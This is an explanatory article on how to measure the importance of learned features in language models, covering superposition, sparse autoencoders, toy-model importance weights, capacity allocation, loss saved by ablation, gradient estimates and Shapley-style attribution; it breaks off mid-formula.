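# Feature importance in language models: measuring it as contribution to loss and estimating it from gradients

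## Features, loss and gradients in a language model

Feature importance in a language model is a measure of how much a single learned feature contributes to the model's predictions. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity associated with some property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, can extract tens of thousands of features from one layer of a model, and in the largest efforts millions. Nobody can examine them all, so it helps to know which ones to look at first. Language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, so one way to rank features is by how much each one improves those predictions.

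### Predicting the next token

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with only four candidates for the token after "So long and thanks for". The model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

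The cross-entropy loss scores the model's prediction against the token that actually came next. At a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in nats. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats, and if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53 nats. A model that put all its probability on the right token would have a loss of zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over a huge number of tokens.

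Because of the logarithm, a difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. Suppose some change inside the network lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.33. The loss rises by 0.29 nats, from 0.82 to 1.11. A fall from 0.04 to 0.03 is much smaller in percentage points but raises the loss by the same amount.

### Activations and the residual stream

To turn text into probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this process in terms of a residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For each token, the model keeps one vector, which starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a learned table. Every layer adds its output to that vector, so at any depth it is the sum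 of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Two kinds of layer add to each token's vector. Attention layers copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and pass its vector through a row of neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum and then apply a nonlinear function. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

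Reading such a vector one coordinate at a time does not work. Rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to have its own meaning. Neurons in an MLP layer are better defined, but most respond to a mixture of things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

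They also give a small calculation that shows how cross-entropy can favour such mixtures. Suppose four equally common situations never coincide, each is followed by its own token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network predicts that situation's token perfectly and spreads its probability over the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the network always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

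### Features as directions

Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats an activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Word embeddings supplied early evidence for this: the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The idea that features correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates a strong version, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. Experiments have refuted the strong version for some models, while much practical success supports the weak one. There is still no satisfactory formal definition of "feature".

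A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, yet language models seem to hold many more features than that, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then have to overlap, which causes interference. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1, a feature present with strength 5 looks, along the other direction, like a feature present with strength 0.5. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can remove much of the faint noise that remains. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions, with a loss that weighted each feature by an importance set in advance. When the features were dense, the networks kept the two most important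 and dropped the others. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them, in overlapping directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in real language models too.

### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition rules out methods such as principal component analysis, which can return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one very wide hidden layer. Researchers train it on the activations of a finished language model and leave the model itself alone. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a number for every entry $i$ in a large dictionary:

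$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i$$

The matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_e$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and at any given token it is zero for almost all of them. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the few that are left:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here the unit vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty makes the SAE use few features per token. Later SAEs enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations or by learning a separate threshold for each feature.

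The dictionaries range in size from hundreds to tens of millions of entries. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, with a target of 80 or 160 active features per token. Dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet have reached 16 million and 34 million entries, although only about 12 million of the Claude 3 Sonnet entries ever become active.

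These figures are settings that a researcher chose, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading them as counts of the features in the model. For the same reason, *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large open collection of SAEs, calls the learned directions "latents" and reserves "feature" for the concepts that the model itself is supposed to represent. Work on feature importance deals with the learned directions, whatever they are called, and separate evidence is needed to show that they match anything the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite a control experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

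No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. The part it misses is the reconstruction error term, $\varepsilon$, which makes the decomposition exact by definition:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained SAEs on a 70-million-parameter model, and the SAEs' error accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations. Even when the error is small, the model's loss can be sensitive to it. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-entry SAE, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. A linear function of the original activation predicts a good part of the error, so it is not random noise.

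Variance explained and loss can also respond differently to the same change in an SAE. He et al. found that increasing the number of active features hardly changed the share of variance their SAEs explained, but generally brought the model's loss closer to the original. For experiments on single features, Marks et al. keep the error term $\varepsilon$ as a separate component, so the model computes exactly what it did before. A researcher can then change one $f_i$ while everything else at that layer stays fixed.

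### Gradients with respect to activations

Making such a change and rerunning the model gives the effect of one feature on one text. Gradients provide information about all the features together and take less computation. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in some set. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that number alone increased slightly. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing gradients. A forward pass runs the text through the network to compute the loss and stores the activations along the way. A backward pass then works from the loss towards the input, using the chain rule to combine the slopes it already has with the derivatives of each layer. One backward pass computes every slope, whereas changing the numbers one by one would take a separate forward pass for each.

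Training repeatedly uses the slopes for the weights to move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight influences the loss only through the activations it helps to produce, so the backward pass also computes the gradient with respect to each activation vector, written $\nabla_x L$. The weights are the same for every token of every text, but an activation vector belongs to one token in one text. Its gradient therefore shows how the loss on that text would change if that vector changed slightly and the weights stayed fixed. Since attention carries information forward, this can include effects on the predictions at later tokens.

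At the network's output, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the probability the model gave that token, minus one if it was the correct next token. In the example with "all" as the true continuation, the slopes are −0.56 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Raising the logit of "all" by 0.1 should therefore lower the loss by 0.056 nats, and it actually lowers it by 0.055. Raising the logit by 1 lowers the loss by 0.44, well below the 0.56 predicted from the slope alone. Gradient estimates are accurate for small changes, but their accuracy for large ones depends on how quickly the slope changes.

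Slopes for features follow directly. When $f_i$ goes up by one unit, the activation vector moves by $d_i$, so the slope of the loss with respect to the feature's activation is the dot product

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = d_i \cdot \nabla_x L$$

After a single backward pass, one dot product per feature gives the slope for every feature in the dictionary. A negative slope means that slightly more of the feature would lower the loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the same idea to a score, such as the logit of one token. The sign is reversed for a score, so a feature contributes positively when it is active and its slope is large and positive. Multiplying a feature's slope by its activation gives an estimate of the feature's importance.

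### Which features matter

In most of machine learning, a feature is an input variable, such as a loan applicant's income or age, and its importance is its share in the model's decision. Methods such as SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients were developed to explain particular decisions, usually by dividing credit among the inputs. For a language model, the inputs are the tokens of the prompt, and the same approach can be used to ask which words most influenced the answer. A learned feature, by contrast, lies between input and output. Nobody supplied or labelled it, and it can become active on thousands of unrelated texts. Before researchers can measure its importance, they have to recover it from the activations, and using an SAE to do this introduces uncertainty.

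We can find a feature, and even understand what activates it, without knowing how important it is. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on single neurons that detect French text. Removing one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. SAE training isn't a reliable guide to importance either, because it favours directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not later layers use them. In a case study by Braun and colleagues (2024), also from the survey, an SAE used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, yet scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A dictionary for a single layer may have 65,000 features, with about a hundred active at any token, so we need a way to tell which ones matter.

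## Importance as a weight in toy models

Ranking features by how much they improve predictions assumes that some matter more than others. Toy models make this assumption explicit, because the researcher sets each feature's importance before training and then observes how it affects what the network learns. Elhage and colleagues designed their small compression networks this way because they expected features in real tasks to differ in importance. In an image classifier that distinguishes dog breeds, for example, a floppy-ear detector reduces the loss a great deal, while another feature might hardly reduce it.

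### The model and its weights

Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ features. Feature $i$ is zero with probability $S_i$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the $n$ numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, like the direction $d_i$ in a language model. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that direction, adds a learned offset $b$ and applies the ReLU. The network represents the feature if the length of $W_i$ is near one, and does not represent it if the length is near zero.

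Importance enters through the loss:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ multiplies the squared error. An error of 0.1 on a feature with importance 1 adds about as much to the loss as an error of 0.32 on a feature with importance 0.1. Multiplying all the importances by the same positive constant leaves the best solution unchanged, so only their ratios matter.

In one run, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features, five dimensions and weights $I_i = 0.7^i$, so each feature counts 70% as much as the one before it and the first five hold 83% of the total weight. Without the ReLU, the network always keeps those five, each in its own dimension, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when the features are dense. For each of the other fifteen, it outputs a constant, the feature's average value.

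As the features become sparser, the less important ones begin to share dimensions. The ReLU network stores them in antipodal pairs, in which the two features have exactly opposite directions. The most important features still have dimensions to themselves at this stage, but at high sparsity every feature the network represents overlaps with others. A larger run, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance weights of $0.9^i$, gave essentially the same results.

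Antipodal pairs work because of the ReLU. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$. The first output is 0.8 and the second is ReLU(−0.8), which is zero, so both are correct. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, $h$ is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0.

### When an unimportant feature gets a place

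For the network without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show what training minimizes:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first sum feature benefit, since it shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second sum interference. Each interference term is weighted by $I_j$, the importance of the feature being disturbed, so overlapping with an important feature adds more to the loss. In the ReLU network, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss when only one feature is active at a time, which lets the network represent more features.

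*Toy Models of Superposition* tests how importance and sparsity interact in networks with two features and one dimension. The first feature's importance was fixed at 1, while the second's varied from 0.1 to 10. The share of inputs on which each feature is active varied from 100% down to 1%, and ten networks were trained at each setting. The second feature was either ignored, stored in the same dimension as the first, or given the dimension to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

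A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is active, and let the second feature have an importance $I$ of at most 1. If the network drops it and outputs its average value, the expected loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If the network stores the two as an antipodal pair, errors arise only when both are active, and the expected loss is $(1+I)\,p^2/6$. The pair is cheaper when

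$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

By this calculation, sharing gives a lower loss for two equally important features when each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the limit is 16%. The loss from dropping a rare feature shrinks in proportion to $p$, but the loss from interference shrinks with $p^2$, so even a feature with a small weight is represented if it is rare enough. The calculation compares only two arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly without the offsets and found another solution at low sparsity, in which both features point the same way.

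### Weight and frequency

In this model, how much a feature matters when it occurs is set separately from how often it occurs. Elhage and colleagues gave all features the same sparsity in most runs, so differences in how the model represented them came from the weights. The two settings are partly interchangeable. Dropping a rare feature adds about $I_i p_i/3$ to the loss, so dropping a feature with weight 1 that is active on 1% of inputs adds about as much as dropping one with weight 0.1 that is active on 10%. The settings are less interchangeable when features share a direction, because interference depends on how often features are active together.

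Later toy models differ in whether they vary feature frequency, importance, or both. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* makes features rarer with rank, usually as a power law $p_i \propto 1/i^{\alpha}$, and uses frequency as importance, with no separate importance weights. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) again sets both frequency and importance by hand, with a power law for frequency and a fixed matrix for how much each feature counts in the target.

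The frequency-only model also shows when the loss can be divided into one contribution per feature. With little superposition, the measured loss closely matched a constant times the summed frequencies of the features the network left out. With strong superposition, the network left out almost no features, so that sum was close to zero, but the loss was not. The loss came from overlaps between features, and each overlap belongs to a pair of features rather than to a single one.

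### Capacity and marginal loss reduction

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the $m$ dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, each member of an antipodal pair has ½, and each of five features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions has ⅖. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions, $D$. Elhage and colleagues had earlier called the same quantity "dimensionality".

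Training then becomes a problem of constrained minimization:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_n} L(C_1,\dots,C_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le C_i \le 1, \quad \sum_i C_i \le D$$

Here $L$ is the lowest loss that the network can reach with a given division of capacity. If extra capacity never raises the loss, the best solution uses up the whole budget. The quantity that decides the division is the marginal loss reduction, $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, which is the rate at which the loss falls as feature $i$ gets a little more capacity. At the optimum there is a common threshold $\theta$ such that

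$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases} \le \theta & \text{if } C_i = 0 \\ = \theta & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1 \\ \ge \theta & \text{if } C_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

In the best division, all features with partial capacity have the same marginal loss reduction, which is the threshold for the other features. If two of them differed, moving a little capacity from the feature with the lower reduction to the one with the higher would reduce the loss. Economists use the same argument for dividing a budget. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal loss reduction is still above the threshold at a capacity of 1, and no capacity if it is below the threshold even at zero. The rule holds for any definition of capacity under which more capacity never increases the loss and some matrix $W$ can produce each allowed division.

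The shape of the curve also affects how capacity is divided among features. If each increase in capacity helps less than the one before, several features can settle at partial capacities. If each increase helps more than the last, it is best to give one feature full capacity before giving any to another, so features don't share dimensions.

This measure of importance is already a gradient of the loss, but with respect to a feature's capacity rather than its activation. It depends on the weight $I_i$, the feature's sparsity and how much capacity the feature already has, so nobody sets it directly as they do $I_i$.

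### A worked example

To get exact numbers, Scherlis and colleagues use a network that computes a single number from its input instead of reconstructing the input. The target is $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network multiplies the input by $W$, squares each of the $D$ results, and adds their sum to an offset. The loss is the squared error, and the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

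Sparsity enters through the kurtosis $k$, the average of $x_i^4$, which measures how much a variable's spread comes from rare large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and uniformly distributed around zero when active, has a kurtosis of $9/(5p)$, so sparser features have higher kurtosis.

In this model, the marginal loss reduction depends on no other feature. Once the lengths of the embedding vectors are at their best values, it is

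$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = 2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2$$

When $k$ is above 3, the curve falls as capacity grows, so features can share. When $k$ is 3 or less, which for these features means being active at least 60% of the time, the $D$ most important features each get a dimension and the rest get nothing. For $k$ above 3, the best division is

$$C_i = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}\right)$$

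where clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, and $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $D$. The paper uses the letter $\lambda$ for the general threshold as well, but the two numbers differ: in this formula, the shared marginal loss reduction is $\theta = 2\lambda^2$.

With four features of importance 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, two dimensions, and $k = 11$ (features active about 16% of the time), the formula becomes $C_i = \mathrm{clip}(1.25\,v_i/\lambda - 0.25)$. If the first feature gets a whole dimension and the last gets nothing, the middle two share the other dimension, so $1.25 \times (0.6 + 0.4)/\lambda - 0.5 = 1$, and $\lambda = 0.833$. This assumption is consistent, since the formula then gives 1.25 for the first feature, which clips to 1, and −0.10 for the last, which clips to 0.

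| Importance $v_i$ | Capacity $C_i$ | Marginal loss reduction at that capacity | Loss removed by that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 3.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column adds up the marginal reductions from zero capacity to the capacity the feature received. The second and third features have the same marginal loss reduction, although the second removes almost three times as much loss. Before training gave them any capacity, their marginal reductions were 18 and 8, and the difference disappeared as the more important feature received more capacity. At the optimum, the gradient can show that the last feature is below the threshold and the first is above it, but it cannot rank the second and third, which share capacity.

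Capacity also depends on how often features are active, so it doesn't directly measure importance either. With the same four importances and features active only 1.8% of the time ($k = 101$), the capacities become 0.97, 0.57, 0.38 and 0.08. The least important feature now has some capacity, and the most important one no longer has quite a full dimension. With features active 60% of the time or more, the capacities are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

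Architecture also makes a difference. Scherlis and colleagues compared their network with the compression network that Elhage and colleagues had used, giving each six features. Both show the same broad pattern: features are ignored, share dimensions or get a dimension to themselves depending on their relative importance and sparsity. In Scherlis and colleagues' own network with three dimensions, if five features have importance 1 and $k = 11$, then by the formula the sixth is ignored below an importance of 0.29 and gets a full dimension above 1.92. In the compression network with three dimensions, a feature can still share even when its importance is orders of magnitude above all the others.

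### Importance that depends on context

A fixed weight $I_i$ implies that an error of a given size on a feature adds the same amount to the loss wherever it occurs, which is unlikely to be true of a language model. For example, a feature that tracks an unclosed bracket may matter a lot in code and very little in a novel. One proposed refinement, conditional importance, lets the weight vary with the context or with the other features present.

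Two features that share a direction can interfere with each other even if they are never important at the same time. Suppose feature A matters only in code and feature B only in fiction, but each occurs equally often in both kinds of text. If they share a direction, B still interferes with A in code. A toy network that receives only the feature values has no information about the kind of text, so its expected loss is the same as if each feature's importance were fixed at its average.

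The result is different if a feature's weight depends on the other features themselves. An antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active, so only the weights at those moments affect its loss. If each feature has zero weight whenever the other is active, the two can share a dimension without adding to the loss.

A network that can recognize the context can represent "A in code" and "B in fiction" instead of the more general features. These two never occur together, and Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to let such features interfere with each other. So conditional importance can lead to more sharing, but only if the features become more specific.

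When the toy networks had no room to represent two features that tended to occur together, they represented the sum of the two as a single feature, which affected the loss more than either did alone. A list with one weight per feature leaves out both this merging and the sum's larger effect on the loss.

### Real models come without weights

In the toy models, the researcher generates the features and chooses the importance weights $I_i$ in the loss. A language model's cross-entropy loss contains no such weights for its internal features. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether anyone could estimate the curve of feature importances, or of feature sparsities, for a real model. They suggested this would probably involve training models of different sizes, or with different amounts of regularization, and inferring the curves from the losses and from how sparsely the neurons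 fired.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* gives a partial answer for frequency. It treats each vocabulary token as a feature and finds that token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. But tokens are only the most visible features of a language model, and a token's frequency does not measure how much it contributes to predictions.

The talk notes *what makes larger models better* (2025) propose a substitute that works for learned features, defining a feature's importance as its largest activation over a large dataset. They test this on four eight-layer transformers of different widths, with an SAE with 24,768 entries trained on each. Features with higher maximum activations tended to have closer counterparts in the other models, with correlation coefficients between 0.66 and 0.78. This is some evidence that strongly activating features are not specific to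 one training run. It does not show that they affect the loss, since a feature can activate strongly along a direction that later layers do not use.

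## Importance in a language model as loss saved

In the toy models, the researcher set each feature's importance by hand. The sparse autoencoder exercises in Callum McDougall's *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, published on LessWrong, used the same importance for every feature. A commenter, wassname, pointed this out and asked how importance would work for a real model and whether anyone had derived it from backpropagation.

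McDougall replied that importance is a proxy for how much a feature reduces the loss when it is present, which can be independent of how often it is present. For a language model, this would be the "average amount that this feature reduces cross entropy loss". McDougall had released a tool for browsing SAE features and gave two examples from it. One feature fires on code that uses Django, a Python framework for building websites, and strongly predicts the token "django". It fires rarely, but its strong predictions are very often correct, so it seems to reduce the loss a great deal. Another feature seemed less useful because it often promotes a token that does not come next, although McDougall thought other features might balance this out. McDougall based these judgments on examples. The tool shows a feature's effect on the loss in particular texts, but not its overall importance.

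Wassname then suggested adding up the gradient with respect to the activations over a few batches of text. McDougall agreed that backpropagation would work and mentioned the capacity paper by Scherlis and colleagues, though that paper uses the gradient with respect to capacity. Whether wassname's gradient measures importance depends on what it is supposed to estimate, and McDougall's one-sentence definition needs more detail before that is clear.

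### Two averages

At a single token $t$, the loss saved by feature $i$ is the loss without the feature minus the loss with it:

$$\Delta_i(t) = L_t^{(-i)} - L_t = \ln \frac{p(y_t)}{p^{(-i)}(y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token that came next, $p$ is the model's normal prediction, and $p^{(-i)}$ is its prediction when a researcher replaces the feature's activation with a reference value, usually zero. Suppose the model gives "django" a probability of 0.74 with the Django feature and 0.10 without it. If "django" comes next, the feature saves ln(0.74/0.10) = ln 7.4, or about 2 nats of loss.

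Now take a text of $N$ tokens in which the feature is active on $N_i$. Its importance when active is the average over those $N_i$ tokens:

$$\bar\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t:\,f_i(t)>0} \Delta_i(t)$$

Its total importance multiplies this average by the share of tokens where the feature is active, $p_i = N_i/N$:

$$T_i = p_i\,\bar\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t:\,f_i(t)>0} \Delta_i(t)$$

If removing a feature changes the loss only at tokens where it is active, its total importance is how much the model's average loss over the whole text would rise without it.

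The two averages can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose feature A fires on 1 token in 10,000 and saves 2 nats each time, while feature B fires on 1 token in 5 and saves 0.01 nats each time. When it fires, A multiplies the probability of the right token by about 7.4, while B raises it by about 1%. By importance when active, A is 200 times as important as B. By total importance, B is ten times as important as A, because B saves an average of 0.002 nats per token and A saves 0.0002.

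McDougall's reply includes both importance when active and total importance. The phrase "when it actually is present" describes importance when active, which is closest to the weight $I_i$ in the toy models. An average over all text, whether or not the feature is present, describes total importance. Importance when active is better suited to finding specialized mechanisms like the Django feature, while total importance is better suited to finding the features whose removal would most increase the loss on typical text.

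Importance when active is also much noisier for rare features. In a sample of a million tokens, A is active on only 100, and many features in a dictionary of 65,000 may be active on two or three. A feature seen three times can appear to save 4 nats because the right token happened to follow each time. Ranking by importance when active will put lucky rare features at the top unless the researcher sets a minimum number of occurrences or uses a very large sample. Total importance is less affected because it multiplies the lucky average by a tiny frequency.

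### Choices that change the number

Both averages depend on the text used to compute them. Bricken and colleagues found a feature in a one-layer transformer that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. In an all-Arabic corpus, the savings on Arabic tokens would count for about 770 times as much in the feature's total importance. Its importance when active would change far less, because most of its active tokens are already Arabic.

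A feature's importance when active also depends on the threshold for counting it as active. When the Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, and when its activation is above 5, 98% are. Averaging over every token with $f_i > 0$ weights weak and strong activations equally. If a feature saves 1 nat on one active token in ten and nothing on the other nine, where it is only weakly active, its importance when active is 0.1 nats. A threshold that excludes those nine raises this to 1 nat and doesn't change total importance.

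**Loss or change in prediction.** Instead of the loss on the true next token, a researcher can measure how far the whole prediction moves when the feature goes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A short calculation connects it to the loss saved. Suppose that in some context each possible next token $y$ follows with a true frequency $q(y)$. The loss saved, averaged over those possible continuations, is

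$$\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p^{(-i)}(y)} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p^{(-i)}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p\big)$$

So a feature saves loss on average if it brings the model's prediction closer to the true frequencies. If the prediction is exactly right ($p = q$), the last term is zero and the average loss saved equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^{(-i)})$, the KL divergence between the original prediction and the one without the feature.

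Suppose a feature raises the probability of one token from 0.2 to 0.5 and scales all the others down in proportion. When that token comes next, the feature reduces the loss by ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92 nats. When any other token comes next, it increases the loss by 0.47 nats. The average loss saved depends on how often the favored token comes next.

| How often the favored token comes next | Average loss saved (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
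|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 34% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 20% | −0.19 | 0.22 |

The KL divergence is the same in every row, since it depends only on the model. It measures how much the model uses the feature, while the loss saved measures whether that use improves its predictions. On text like its training data, a language model's probabilities tend to be fairly accurate, so the two should be close on average. They can differ more on unfamiliar text, where a feature may change the prediction a lot and make it worse. KL divergence has less random variation, because it does not depend on which token came next.

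**Activations that raise the loss.** In the 50% row, the feature lowers the loss on half of its active tokens and raises it on the other half. A feature can do this while working correctly. A 50% prediction is well calibrated if it comes true half the time, and a feature that raises the probability of one token must lower the probability of others, some of which will come next. Bricken and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they set the Arabic feature to zero throughout a short text. The predictions of all the tokens in Arabic script got worse, but the prediction of the full stop improved. Across their examples, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

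The average of the signed values in the 50% row is 0.22 nats, and the average of their absolute values is 0.69. The signed average measures how much worse the model would be without the feature. The absolute average is useful for finding features with strong effects in either direction, such as McDougall's second example, but it also ranks a feature highly if it only adds noise. Importance here therefore means the signed average, with positive values for features that lower the loss.

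**Later tokens.** In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the MLP comes after the only attention layer, so a feature in the MLP at one token affects only the prediction made at that token. In a deeper model, attention can carry the feature forward. A feature that is active on the name of a character at the start of a story might save almost nothing at the next token and a lot when the name returns 300 tokens later. To count this, the loss saved at token $t$ has to include the change in loss at every later token as well:

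$$\Delta_i^{\text{all}}(t) = \sum_{s \ge t} \left(L_s^{(-i \text{ at } t)} - L_s\right)$$

The total loss a feature saves depends on how much text follows. A saving of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 300 later tokens and 0.3 nats over 30. Removing a feature at one token also measures something different from removing it everywhere in the text. If a feature for an article's topic is active on 50 tokens, removing it at one leaves 49 others for attention to read, and the loss may hardly change. The sum of 50 such removals could be far below the effect of removing all 50 at once. A gradient estimate has to cover the same later tokens and the same kind of removal as the measurement it is compared with. A backward pass from the loss summed over a whole text includes the later tokens, so comparing it with the measured loss on the next token alone would make an accurate estimate look wrong.

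### The older definition for input variables

Long before SAEs, statisticians measured the importance of input variables by removing them. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, works on any model that predicts an outcome from a table of data. To measure how important income is to a loan model, for example, a researcher shuffles the income column, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, and records how much the model's error rises. The shuffled column has the same values as before, but it no longer carries information about the applicant.

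*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that many later methods share this idea and differ in three choices: how to remove a variable, which model behavior to measure, and how to summarize the results. Loss saved fits this scheme, except that the variable removed is a feature's activation instead of an input. Removal sets the activation to a reference value, the behavior is the cross-entropy loss, and the summary is the average over tokens of the effect of removing one feature at a time. The companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), adds that ways of removing variables are interchangeable between methods, so a researcher can change how the feature is removed and keep the same loss and summary.

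A known weakness of removing one feature at a time is that the result depends on which other features are present. Bricken and colleagues found several features that respond to Arabic script, including one that fires on the prefix "al-" (the Arabic definite article) in places where the main Arabic feature does not. Suppose two such features both fire on a token and either is enough to produce a good prediction, so the loss is 3 nats with neither and 1 nat with one or both. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so each has an importance of zero, although removing both raises the loss by 2 nats. If the model instead needs both features, so the loss is 1 nat with both and 3 nats otherwise, each has an importance of 2 nats. Their importances then add up to 4 nats, although together they reduce the loss by only 2.

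SAGE, the method that Covert and colleagues proposed in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), is meant to handle this. It measures importance as predictive power, just as permutation importance does, but it divides the credit using the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine starting with no variables, adding them one at a time in a random order, and recording how much the loss falls when variable $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average fall over all possible orders:

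$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

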